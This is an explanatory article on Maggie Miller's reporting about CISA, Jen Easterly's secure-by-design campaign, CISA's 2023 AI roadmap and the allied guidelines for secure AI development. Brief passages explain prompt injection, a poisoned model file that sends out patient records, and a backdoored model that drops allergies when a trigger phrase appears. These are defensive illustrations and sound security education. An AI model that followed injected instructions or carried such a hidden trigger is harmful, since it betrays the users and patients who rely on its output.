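# Maggie Miller's reporting on CISA, artificial intelligence and secure by design under Jen Easterly

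## Who is Maggie Miller, and what was CISA asking of technology companies?

Maggie Miller is a Washington reporter who covers cybersecurity for Politico, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency within the US Department of Homeland Security. Jen Easterly, a former Army intelligence officer, directed CISA from 2021 to January 2025. She spent much of that time pressing technology companies to make their products "secure by design", meaning that they should build security in from the start rather than leave customers to fix the products later. She first developed the idea for ordinary software and later applied it to AI.

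### Miller's beat

Miller graduated from American University in 2017 with a degree in journalism and a minor in international relations, as Roush reported in *The Hill hires Miller to cover cybersecurity* (2019). As a student she interned at the British Embassy and at Voice of America, where she helped cover the 2016 presidential election. Her first cybersecurity reporting job was at Inside Cybersecurity, a trade publication, where she wrote about election security, self-driving vehicles, rules for internet-connected devices and cybersecurity debates in Congress. Covering cars and connected devices was useful preparation for her later work, since both raise the question of who is responsible for software flaws in products people have bought and rely on.

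She moved to The Hill, which covers Congress for a general readership, in May 2019, and to Politico in January 2022, as Talking Biz News announced. In November 2025 she still described herself on the social network Bluesky as Politico's cybersecurity reporter. She covers a wide range of cybersecurity topics. Before the 2024 election she appeared on a podcast run by the security company Forcepoint. *Understanding Cyber Threats in Elections and Infrastructure with Maggie Miller* covers the Ticketmaster hack, China, satellite vulnerabilities and election security.

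Miller's fullest account of how she picks stories is an interview with a public relations firm, Gregory Agency's *What Maggie Miller of The Hill looks for in a cybersecurity story* (2020). When deciding whether to write a story, she said, she thought about "how it could relate back to the federal government" and its wider impact on the American public. Her examples were a big data breach at a well-known company and the outcome of a congressional hearing. In her trade-press years at Inside Cybersecurity, she had written heavily about how regulators made cyber rules for particular sectors, for readers who worked in the field and wanted the detail. She said such stories often did not work at The Hill, where a story needed a much larger impact. She valued sources who answered quickly and could explain a complex issue clearly to most readers.

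When asked for the most overlooked election story of 2020, she named the security of the vote, which she credited to four years of work by election officials and social media platforms after Russia's interference in 2016. She also expected ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) to get more attention. Six months later, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast.

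This interview may not reflect how Miller chose stories at Politico. She was telling publicists what The Hill wanted, more than a year before she joined Politico, whose readers include many of the policy professionals she had once written for at Inside Cybersecurity. Some of her Politico work appeared in Weekly Cybersecurity, a Monday newsletter with several contributors, which could run an item on a single agency document that a general-interest front page would not. Still, the test she described in 2020, that a story should involve federal action and affect the public, fits CISA's software campaign rather well.

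### What CISA can order, and what it can only ask

In November 2018, President Trump signed the law that created CISA from an older part of the Department of Homeland Security. The agency described itself as the "national coordinator for critical infrastructure security" in its *Readout* of an Easterly visit to Pittsburgh. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, hospitals and telecommunications, whose failure would endanger the public. Private companies own much of it and write nearly all the software it runs on.

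CISA's power to give orders is mostly limited to federal civilian agencies, and does not extend to the military or the intelligence services. In November 2021, for instance, it ordered civilian agencies to fix, by set deadlines, every flaw on a list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Software companies have no such duty. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but that law does not require software companies to build products that resist attacks.

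So CISA had to persuade technology makers. Some people saw this as a strength. According to one statement at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, secure by design had "worked because it has been voluntary", since companies could adopt it at a speed and scale that suited their business. But the companies that most need a voluntary scheme may be the least likely to join it, and Easterly's own account of the software market gives some support to that worry.

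### Easterly's argument

Easterly was already making the case in January 2023 at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Cybersecurity Dive reported that she said the technology underlying critical infrastructure "was created effectively in an insecure way" and that nothing would change until priorities and incentives did. She cited annual cybercrime damages of $6 trillion, rising to $10.5 trillion in 2025. These figures come from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures and are best read as projections.

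Easterly set out the full argument in February. She and Eric Goldstein, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, published an essay called *Stop Passing the Buck on Cybersecurity* in the magazine Foreign Affairs. On 27 February she spoke at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, under a title adapted from Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars.

Easterly opened *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed* (2023) with the Chinese balloon that an American fighter had shot down off South Carolina that month. The whole country had watched the balloon, while daily intrusions by Chinese government hackers rarely made national news. She called those intrusions "a symptom, rather than a cause", and said the cause was "unsafe technology products". This is a strong claim, because an intrusion needs both an attacker and a weakness, and calling one of them the cause is partly a decision about where to intervene. The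 decision is sensible, though, because Washington has little hold over hackers in China and much more over companies that sell software in the United States.

Customers bear most of the harm from weak security. Easterly's examples included a school district that had to close, a hospital patient sent elsewhere, a family cheated of its savings and a 160-year-old college that shut for good after a ransomware attack. The Foreign Affairs essay said the burden falls "disproportionately on consumers and small organizations", which know least about the threat and can do least about it. The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, highlighted this passage, and Google (2023) quoted it and agreed. Easterly conceded that nobody can add up the total harm, because it is spread thinly and many victims, perhaps most, never report an attack. That makes the problem easy to ignore, and it means her claim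 about its size rests more on examples than on a count.

Easterly and Goldstein wrote that the incentives for developing and selling technology "have eclipsed safety in importance". Suppose one company ships a product in March with ten new features, and a rival ships in September with fewer features and fewer flaws. Buyers can see the features and the release date but not the flaws, so the first company gets the sales. When an attacker exploits a flaw two years later, a hospital that bought the product pays for the recovery, while the company pays for a patch. Easterly put it more bluntly in another Foreign Affairs essay in October 2025, after leaving office, writing that without an enforceable standard or a penalty, unsafe design is "a rational business choice".

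In the speech, Easterly explained why customers put up with flawed software by borrowing an idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how people grow so used to breaking their own safety rules that they no longer see it as breaking them. Easterly's example from software was "Patch Tuesday", the day each month when customers expect a batch of repairs for products they have already paid for. When a company suffers a breach, people ask why it had not installed the patch, but Easterly asked why the product had needed so many patches.

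She then compared software to cars. For the first half of the 20th century, conventional wisdom blamed accidents on bad drivers. Carmakers later built in seatbelts, airbags and bodies that crumple to absorb the impact of a crash, and today no buyer would accept paying extra for a seatbelt. On this view, software makers should stop treating security as a paid extra.

One of Easterly's more specific requests was that companies move to memory-safe programming languages such as Rust, Go or Java. In older languages, especially C and C++, a programmer's mistake can expose parts of a computer's memory that the program should never touch, and attackers use such mistakes to take control. Easterly said these errors account for around two-thirds of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft and Google have found about the same share in their own large C and C++ products, but the figure is probably too high for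 software in general. Her best evidence that the switch works came from Google, which had written much of the new code in Android 13 in Rust and had so far found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code.

CISA also asked companies to turn on multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, by default. Apple had done so, and 95% of iCloud users had MFA, compared with fewer than 3% of Twitter users. About a quarter of Microsoft's enterprise customers used it, as did only about a third of their administrator accounts, which attackers most want to control. These populations differ, so the default setting may not explain the whole gap, but greater care among Apple's customers is unlikely to explain a difference between 95% and 3%.

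Easterly called regulation one tool and "not a panacea". She put more weight on purchasing, as did the essay. In a passage in Security Boulevard's *Innovation at the Expense of Cybersecurity?* (2023), she and Goldstein ask for "increasingly stringent" security requirements in federal procurement. She also wanted legislation to stop makers from disclaiming liability in their contracts, with a safe harbour, or legal shield, for companies that develop software securely. Of all her proposals, this one would have changed the March-versus-September calculation most directly, but it was also the furthest from CISA's reach because only Congress could write such a law.

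BSA (2023), a trade group for software companies, objected to the car comparison because drivers can generally trust other drivers not to crash into them on purpose, whereas cyber incidents are the work of malicious people, often funded by a hostile state. BSA is right, and the difference matters because attackers, unlike the forces in a car crash, look for ways around protections, so no list of security features will stay sufficient for long. But cars also come with door locks, which exist because of malicious people, and nobody tells buyers to fit their own. The objection is a good reason to doubt any promise that good design will end break-ins, but a much weaker reason to make customers responsible for adding basic protections themselves.

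Easterly and Goldstein had written that government compelled carmakers to adopt measures "with proven better outcomes". The Internet Security Alliance replied that there was virtually no evidence that existing cybersecurity regulation worked, let alone that it was worth the cost. It preferred voluntary handbooks for company boards. The alliance's demand for proof is fair, and Easterly had at least a partial answer for MFA and memory-safe languages.

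### The April 2023 principles, and a router

On 13 April 2023 CISA turned the argument into guidance, together with the National Security Agency, the FBI and seven agencies from Australia, Canada, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. CISA staff noted that ten agencies on one document was a record for them. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) sets out three principles for software makers:

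1. The burden of security should not fall solely on the customer. Makers should take ownership of how secure their customers turn out to be after the purchase.
2. Makers should embrace "radical transparency and accountability". They should share what they learn from customers' use of a product, such as how many have turned on strong authentication, and publish complete and accurate records of the flaws they find. The agencies warned against treating a high count of published flaws as a bad mark, since it can also mean that people are looking properly.
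3. Senior executives should lead the work. They decide how a company spends its money, and engineers cannot put security ahead of a release date on their own authority.

The agencies also distinguished secure by design, which concerns how a company builds a product, from secure by default, which means customers receive the product with its protections already switched on, at no extra charge.

For example, suppose a small clinic buys a router, and the maker has given every unit of that model the same administrator password, printed in a manual that anyone can find online. The router is secure only if somebody at the clinic knows that the password is a danger, finds the setting and changes it. The maker may have published a "hardening guide", a list of steps for locking the device down, but many customers never learn that such guides exist, and the agencies observed that attackers can use them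 to find weak points. If nobody changes the password, an attacker who scans the internet for that model can log in. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying a short list of factory passwords.

Under the April guidance, the maker ships the router without a shared password, and the router requires the administrator to set a strong one during installation. MFA for administrators is on by default, and the router keeps reminding anyone who has not enrolled. Logs that would reveal an intruder are included at no extra charge. The maker replaces the hardening guide with a "loosening guide", which explains in plain language what the clinic risks if it relaxes a setting. The clinic still has to choose a password and keep it safe, but the maker now does once most of the work it used to leave to each customer. As a result, a clinic that knows nothing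 about routers gets a reasonably safe one.

The agencies admitted that building products to be secure by design may raise development costs, and that these products "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities", but argued that makers would save on maintenance and patching in the long run. Much of the saving probably goes to customers who avoid break-ins, and makers see little of it unless buyers reward them. That would help explain why more makers haven't already adopted the approach.

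The agencies therefore addressed buyers as well. They advised organisations to assess a product's security before purchase, to let their IT departments push back, and to have a senior executive sign off in writing on any risk the organisation chose to accept. A clinic buying one router cannot bargain on those terms the way a federal department or a large bank can. The agencies could not force the seller to comply either. According to a disclaimer at the end of the document, it "does not automatically serve as a regulatory document".

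## What did Miller report about CISA and AI?

While Easterly ran CISA, Miller's reporting on AI was mostly about officials' fears of the technology and very little about the agency's own plans for it. Her two main pieces on AI were a July 2023 article on a general's confirmation hearing and a November 2023 report from a security conference in Canada. No article by her on CISA's AI roadmap, its guidelines with allied agencies or secure by design has turned up, though some of her work is behind the paywall of Politico Pro, the outlet's subscription service. Her other coverage of CISA includes a report on Representative Eric Swalwell and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the agency's hub for working with companies on threats. One of Miller's colleagues wrote Politico's fullest account of Easterly's views on AI.

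### A general's warning about elections

Miller reported that Lieutenant General Timothy Haugh, President Biden's nominee to lead both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, warned at his Senate hearing in July 2023 about generative AI and its possible effect on elections. Alongside the warning, she quoted Easterly, who had called the risks of AI "epoch-defining".

The pairing was sensible because Haugh was in line to run the military and intelligence side of election defence, while CISA helped state and local officials protect the voting itself. But the single adjective, "epoch-defining", showed only that Easterly was worried, not what she wanted companies to do. National Law Review's *CISA Director Urges Regulation of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes a Reuters report that she said at Vanderbilt University in May that the country could not "afford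 to make the same mistakes with this epoch-defining technology" as with the internet, software and social media. Her secure by design argument was that companies had shipped earlier products first and dealt with the dangers later, and here she applied it to AI. She used the adjective there to describe the technology, but she may have used it about the risks on another occasion, so this does not prove a misquotation.

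Haugh's concerns went beyond elections. An agency report, TechCentral's *Likely new NSA boss warns of AI dangers* (2023), also mentioned the possibility that China would export repressive technologies. Elections were the obvious choice for a Washington reporter sixteen months before a presidential election, and they met the test Miller had described in 2020, that a story should matter to the public at large.

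On election night in 2024, Cait Conley, a senior adviser at CISA, told reporters that generative AI had made it easier for malicious actors to run disinformation campaigns and use cyber tools. Livesay (2024) reported in *CISA's Conley* that she did not think it had been a "game-changer" for election security. Conley spoke while polls were still closing, before anyone could have properly studied AI's effect, and CISA had a stake in public confidence.

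Miller herself had come to a similar view before the vote. On Forcepoint's podcast in October 2024, she said that, from what she had heard, there had been "less of the doomsday scenario" than people expected. Microsoft had linked some AI-generated images to China. She thought China was trying more to exploit divisions in American society than to sway the election. Most of the fake posts she knew of had small audiences, but a few had spread before anyone debunked them, especially on TikTok, and she noted that some people keep believing what they saw first. The tactic Haugh identified was real, but its reach in 2024 seems to have been modest.

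### Halifax, November 2023

In November 2023, Miller spent a weekend at the Halifax International Security Forum, which has brought together officials from the world's democracies since 2009. Hundreds of military leaders, diplomats, activists and lawmakers attended. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza took up most of the three days, but a panel on innovation and some of the dinner and breakfast discussions covered AI. The topic had been absent from the programme from at least 2019 through 2022, when the forum met days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

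In Miller's reporting, two Republican senators gave opposite accounts of how much AI mattered. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, his party's senior member on the Armed Services Committee's cyber subcommittee, said at a press conference that AI had come up in some form in all the different meetings. Jim Risch of Idaho, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, said, "I haven't had any [AI] conversations while I've been here". Their jobs probably explain part of the difference, since people who want to talk about military technology will seek out Rounds. Politicians also use words like "all" and "any" loosely. The report was closer to Risch's account, describing AI as a public talking point that gave way to the wars in private.

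The text ran on 20 November in Joseph Gedeon's *AI seeps into international democracy conference* (2023), an edition of the Weekly Cybersecurity newsletter. Gedeon credited the reporting to Miller and pointed Pro subscribers to her longer version, so the facts and quotations are hers, but some of the wording may be his.

CISA does not appear in Gedeon's item, although it released two AI documents at around that time. The agency had published its AI roadmap on 14 November, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *United States Department of Homeland Security Publishes First AI Roadmap* (2023). On 26 November, CISA (2023) announced its guidelines for secure AI development, a joint project with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Either would have fit an item headed "AI for the allies", but the guidelines were not yet public, and most reporters would not look for a civilian agency's planning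 document at a conference about two wars.

In Halifax, James Appathurai, a NATO official responsible for emerging security challenges, told Miller that the alliance was arranging for its members to pay private companies to defend Ukraine's networks. Companies such as Microsoft and Google Cloud's Mandiant had given such help free since the invasion, and he did not want to leave it "to the whims of their CEOs". Easterly similarly complained that, with software, the public's safety depended on what companies found worth providing. A Taiwanese official in Halifax told Miller that the island hoped to beat China on AI capabilities.

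### AI as threat and tool

In 2023, officials tended to say that attackers would exploit AI and that defenders could use it too. Easterly began with the danger when she spoke to journalists on a fellowship programme on 3 April, ten days before CISA released its secure by design principles. According to National Press Foundation's *CISA Chief* (2023), she said that nuclear weapons were arguably the most powerful technology of the last century and that AI is the most powerful of this one. She said that governments built nuclear weapons and "had the incentive to keep them safe", whereas the companies building AI were competing for profit.

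This history is a bit generous to governments, which also raced each other and had accidents. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. But her earlier, narrower claim about ordinary software, that competition rewards speed over safety, also holds for AI, whether or not AI is anything like a bomb.

Easterly made the case at greater length a month later in Nashville, at Vanderbilt University's *Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats* (2023). CyberScoop's *Top US cyber official warns AI may be the ‘most powerful weapon’* (2023) reports that she asked the audience to imagine terrorists and criminals with how-to guides and automatic shopping lists for cyber, chemical and biological weapons. She said one person would use AI to plan a dinner party and another would use it to plan an attack. She described the consequences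 of putting speed before security as "pretty steep but not existential" so far, and said AI was different.

That goes well beyond anything in Easterly's Carnegie Mellon speech in February, and the weapons example only partly supports it. Someone with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill, so the danger depends heavily on how much of the skill a model can supply. CyberScoop quoted no estimate of that from her. She also expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 shortly before the 2024 election, but it arrived in August 2025. She may still have been right about the urgency, but the forecast shows how uncertain the timetable was.

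Easterly's proposals were more moderate than her warnings. She favoured "smart use of regulation" and said innovation need not come at the expense of safety or security. She said China had already set limits to make AI reflect Chinese values, and that the United States should do the same for democratic values. Her warnings got wider coverage. Later in May, VOA reported her line about the "most powerful weapon of our time" alongside a statement, signed by OpenAI's chief executive among others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

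General Paul Nakasone, who then held both posts that Haugh later took over, also spoke at the summit. In an interview with a student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023), he said AI would change life more than the smartphone had and that the country needed safeguards to match. He also said generative AI could let someone create a persuasive story for an influence campaign in "moments as opposed to months". That speed explains the election warning Miller reported in July. Foreign governments had always been able to invent stories about a candidate, but now they could quickly produce many versions and try them all.

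Easterly also talked about using AI for defence. She said at Vanderbilt that CISA was working out how to use AI itself, and that she was interested in having it review code and translate existing code into memory-safe languages. Translation would make her advice about languages such as Rust easier to follow. A company can easily write its next program in a safer language, but it may also own decades of working C and C++ code that nobody has time to rewrite. An AI model could draft the new version, and engineers could run both versions on the same inputs to see whether the results match. They would need to test thoroughly, because a translation that removes a memory flaw but changes what the program does could cause a different failure.

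Politico's fullest account of these remarks was an item by John Sakellariadis, not Miller, in the newsletter of 8 May 2023. He contrasted the promise of translating code into safer languages with the risks of more convincing phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and wider access to knowledge about weapons.

Miller said on the Forcepoint podcast that AI had "great promises" and might help intelligence agencies sort through billions of items of data and spot terrorist plots, as well as help with cancer research. She said it could also "supercharge" disinformation and make low-level cyberattacks easier. She gave the example of spam from criminals who are not English speakers. Readers can often spot it by the grammatical errors, but AI can now correct those, which makes the standard advice to look for them much less useful.

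Miller doubted that Washington would keep up with AI. She said technology moved at the speed of light and government was the turtle. She thought AI might go the same way as privacy, where both parties agree that something needs doing but Congress has still not passed a federal law. She was talking about Congress and government in general and did not single out CISA.

Easterly's emphasis moved towards defence over time. Nextgov's *CISA releases roadmap to guide its AI efforts* (2023) quoted her description of AI in the roadmap as the "most powerful technology of our lifetimes", a phrase without the word "weapon". At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, she told reporters that "a lot of resources" had gone into using AI for defence, according to *Easterly sees artificial intelligence as key to cyber defense* (Mitchell, 2024). *Easterly emphasizes power of artificial intelligence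 for software security* (Friedman, 2025) reported that by October 2025, after leaving office, she was talking about AI's potential to end cybersecurity as it exists today. These statements are compatible with her earlier alarm. If AI can find flaws in software, it matters a great deal whether the maker or the attacker runs it first, which is a reason to want makers to look for flaws before they ship.

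Discussion of AI as a threat or a tool can leave out the security of AI products themselves. Attackers can target an AI model just as they target a router, and Easterly said at Vanderbilt that CISA was looking at how to protect models. The roadmap passage that Akin Gump quoted includes protecting AI systems among its aims, along with using AI for defence and deterring its misuse. Secure by design applies most directly to protecting AI systems, because a company has far more control over how it builds a model than over what every user does with it. The subject is also awkward for a short news story because there is no villain or election to focus on.

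### Who wrote what in the newsletter

Each edition of Weekly Cybersecurity has a lead writer, who often writes as "I", and sometimes a line crediting colleagues for help. Blogs have reposted copies of the emails with the bylines included. A credit for Miller does not mean that she wrote a given item. For example, the edition of 1 May 2023 credits her with help, but its long item on AI was based on Sakellariadis's week at RSA, a large security conference in San Francisco.

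In *How hackers are saving AI*, Sakellariadis (2023) argued that security specialists were ahead of much of Washington on AI. Rob Joyce, the NSA's cybersecurity director, told him he was "very concerned" about the theft of American AI companies' intellectual property and said the agency was already helping those companies defend themselves. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, said that "security is a subset of quality", which is close to Easterly's position on ordinary software.

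Three weeks later, on 22 May, Miller wrote the newsletter in place of Sakellariadis. *World leaders vow secure critical systems at G-7* (Miller, 2023) led with the summit in Hiroshima, then covered the FBI's misuse of a surveillance law and a breach at Washington's metro system. Its news items included one line on AI, which linked to a Washington Post story about whether the technology would destroy humanity. CISA appeared because it had won a creativity award. Easterly had spoken at Vanderbilt seventeen days earlier, but Sakellariadis had already covered the speech. The closest the newsletter came to secure by design was mentioning software security principles from the Quad, a partnership of the United States, Australia, Japan and India. Miller also quoted the G-7 leaders' promise to support "open, voluntary and consensus-based standards" for new technology. Companies would have been as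 free to decline those standards as they were to decline CISA's guidance.

Miller's Bluesky posts between May and November 2025 were mainly about hacks, appointments and cuts at federal cyber agencies, and often linked to stories for Pro subscribers. AI came up in posts she shared about a dispute between Politico's management and its newsroom union over the company's use of the technology.

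## What did the AI roadmap and the allied guidelines ask for?

In 2023, while officials warned publicly about how people might misuse AI, CISA's staff were also working on how to stop attackers from breaking into AI products. They concluded that AI makers should do largely what the agency was already asking of other software makers. CISA made this case in an August article and published its AI roadmap in mid-November. Later that month, it issued guidelines for AI developers with agencies from Britain and 16 other countries. None of these documents imposed legal duties on companies.

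### AI as ordinary software

Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser there, wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that discussions of AI "often swirl with mysticism". They argued that AI is simply "a type of software system" and that its engineers were neglecting precautions that other software engineers had long taken.

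One of those precautions concerns the files in which developers save trained models for other people to load. A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, but some file formats can also hold code that runs when someone opens the file. Anyone who opens a downloaded model may therefore be running a stranger's program. Lai and Spring wanted the systems that process these files to guard against such code and to be written in memory-safe languages.

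They also wanted AI engineers to use vulnerability identifiers. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly known flaw a number, so that researchers, suppliers and hospitals can be sure they are discussing the same one. They wanted software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a product's components, to include AI models and the data behind them. The value of such lists became obvious in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging component, and many organisations could not tell which of their products contained it.

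Lai and Spring accepted that AI has some problems of its own. For example, an attacker can alter an image so that a self-driving car misreads the road or security camera software misses an object. But they argued that such attacks matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, since an attacker can also change a model's output by breaking into the computer it runs on.

That order of priorities made sense for 2023, but it works less well for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a language model then follows. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. A CVE number would help people discuss the problem but wouldn't give them a fix.

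### The roadmap's five lines of effort

In its AI roadmap for 2023 and 2024, CISA (2023) divided its plans into five "lines of effort". The first was using AI in its own work. CISA promised to make an inventory of the ways it used AI and tell the public what was on it. The inventory matters because an agency can't check its AI systems for bias or security flaws if it doesn't know where they are.

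The second line of effort, assuring AI systems, was the closest to Easterly's campaign. CISA would bring AI into its secure by design programme and check that SBOM tools could handle AI software. It also promised to test coordinated disclosure on an AI vulnerability. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately so that the maker has time to fix it before the public learns of it. The test could show whether a procedure built for ordinary software also works for flaws in AI models.

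CISA wrote in the roadmap that AI manufacturers "must follow secure by design principles". In a Q&A about the roadmap, CISA said only that they "are encouraged to". The second wording was more accurate, because CISA could only ask manufacturers to follow the principles.

The roadmap's third line of effort was to protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI. CISA promised to set up JCDC.AI, a group within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. AI companies, government partners and infrastructure operators would talk through simulated incidents in 2024 and comment on a draft playbook for responding to real ones. CISA planned to publish the playbook in late 2024 but released it in January 2025.

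The threat behind this line has since become routine. In an alert dated 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, CISA reported "numerous incidents" in which intruders had used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA said the tools made attackers faster and let them reach more targets, but did not change the vulnerabilities they went after. Its advice began with familiar measures such as patching promptly and using strong authentication. This supports Lai and Spring's emphasis on basic security, although they wrote about attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use AI.

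The fourth line of effort was working with partners. CISA promised to "co-develop and co-seal" guidance, meaning that several agencies would write a document together and put their names on it. It did so within two weeks, when the allied guidelines came out. Under the fifth line, staff training, CISA promised to recruit interns, fellows and employees with AI expertise and to teach its workforce about the law and ethics of AI as well as the technology.

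The weakest part of the roadmap is how CISA proposed to measure success. For its work on malicious use of AI, it would count its publications and engagements. For its work with partners, it would measure the share of its AI documents written with others. CISA could do well on both measures without any AI product becoming harder to attack. The measure for assuring AI systems was better because it was based on whether more organisations followed CISA's advice, but the agency did not explain how it would find out. CISA called the measures "notional" and admitted that good ones were hard to identify.

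### What the executive order required

Some of this work was compulsory for the government. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, two weeks before the roadmap appeared. The text in the Federal Register (2023) contains four tasks that CISA took up:

- Within 90 days, and every year after that, agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of using AI in their sectors. They had to coordinate with CISA's director on risks that cut across sectors.
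- Within 180 days, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to work the AI Risk Management Framework into security guidelines for infrastructure operators. The framework is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- Also within 180 days, the Secretary had to complete a pilot project that used AI, such as large language models, to find and fix flaws in important government systems.
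- The White House budget office had to advise agencies on outside testing of AI, and to develop that advice with CISA. It was to cover red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker to find a system's flaws.

The order gave two of these jobs to the Secretary, not to CISA by name, but CISA is part of the Secretary's department and listed all four among its own responsibilities. CISA appears to have added JCDC.AI, the disclosure test and the SBOM work.

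Once the guidelines for infrastructure operators were complete, the order also required senior White House officials to coordinate steps within 240 days to make all or part of them mandatory. If the department finished the guidelines on time, that deadline fell just before Christmas 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on the website CustomsMobile. Mandatory guidelines would have put the duty on operators such as power companies and hospitals, which mostly buy AI from others, whereas Easterly had spent two years arguing that the maker should carry more of that burden.

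### Who signed the allied guidelines, and whom they address

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work on the allied guidelines and launched them on 27 November 2023. Twenty-three agencies and ministries signed them. The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists their 18 countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China did not sign them, although it had signed the declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit earlier that month.

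Seventeen outside organisations contributed to the guidelines, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the advice probably stays close to what large developers already thought reasonable. Meta, which published some of the most widely used downloadable models, was not among them.

The UK NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* is mainly for "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. This includes companies that build on somebody else's model. The agencies reasoned that users seldom see or know enough about a system to judge its risks, so suppliers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. If a supplier cannot remove a risk, it should tell those users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

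The guidelines are not binding. *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as recommendations. They were agreed among government agencies and came with no inspections or penalties for developers who ignored them. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, nevertheless called them "an historic agreement that developers must invest" in protecting customers.

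The guidelines are also narrower than the phrase "secure AI" may suggest. They cover all machine learning, from small models to the most advanced, but not older AI that follows rules written by a programmer. The agencies asked providers to test a system's security before release but left tests of safety and fairness out of scope. A medical chatbot could therefore meet the guidelines and still give dangerous advice, as long as no attacker had caused it. The agencies asked for "appropriate and effective" security evaluation but set no pass mark, so each provider decides what that means.

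### One model file through the four stages

The agencies organised their advice by the four stages of a product's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Suppose a company wants to sell clinics a program that turns a doctor's notes into referral letters. It cannot afford to train its own language model, so it plans to download a pretrained one from a public website, where somebody has uploaded a copy of a popular model with malicious instructions hidden in the file. If the program loads that file on a clinic's computer, the instructions could send patient records to the attacker while the letters look normal.

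At the design stage, the agencies wanted providers to work out how an attacker might harm the system, ask whether the task needs AI, and make the safest settings the default. The company could pay to use a model on another firm's servers instead of downloading the model file, but then patient notes would leave the clinic. If it downloads the file, it should treat it as "untrusted third-party code" by scanning it and first opening it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the code cannot reach anything valuable. The company should also choose loading software that can block untrusted models, and let the finished program read only the notes it needs.

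During development, the company obtains the file and starts building. The agencies advised providers to get components from verified suppliers, apply their usual security standards to those suppliers and document what they use. So the company goes to the model's original publisher and checks the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Changing even one number in the file produces a different hash, so the tampered copy would fail the check. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher released, so the company still has to decide whether it trusts the publisher. It then records the model's source, version and hash in the product's SBOM.

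At deployment, providers should protect the model from theft and tampering, prepare for incidents and release the product only after security tests. The company computes a hash of its finished model and adds a digital signature that shows who issued the file. The program can then check both automatically and refuse to load a file that someone has swapped. The company also tells the clinic which security tasks the clinic must still handle, such as deciding who may log in, and supplies audit logs at no extra charge.

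Operation and maintenance begins once clinics are using the program. The agencies asked providers to watch for changes in a system's behaviour, send updates automatically and share what they learn about flaws. When the publisher releases a better model, the company repeats its scans and tests, because the new model may behave differently even if the rest of the program is unchanged. If researchers find malicious code in the old model, the SBOM shows which versions of the program contain that model, so the company can repair them and warn its customers.

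The clinic never has to inspect a model file, which few clinics would know how to do. In principle, the model's publisher should take responsibility too, but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to. The company selling the letter program may be the first in the supply chain with a name and a reputation to lose.

These checks can miss a model that somebody has trained to misbehave, for example by leaving out a patient's allergies whenever a certain phrase appears in the notes. The file can still be safe to load, and a scanner that looks for hidden code would find nothing because the problem is in the weights. Testing might reveal it, but only if a tester happened to try the phrase.

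### Later joint guidance

The next documents were mostly for organisations that use AI. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) announced the first on 15 April 2024. The NSA led it, and CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain signed. It is for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems built by outside developers.

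In NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the agencies told these organisations to inspect imported models in a secure development zone before considering them for use. A hospital group that installs an outside model itself therefore takes on some of the checks that the letter company made for the clinic. The agencies exempted organisations that only use AI systems other people run. This advice is reasonable for a large organisation with its own security staff, but it hands part of the work back to the customer.

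On 22 May 2025, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the agencies followed with guidance on the data used to train and run AI. The signers were the same, except that Canada was missing. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) partly addresses the problem of badly trained models. It recommends that developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) certify that their training data contained no "known compromised data", and that buyers be cautious about models without that assurance. The assurance is limited because it covers only known compromises, and an attacker who has corrupted the data will try to keep it secret.

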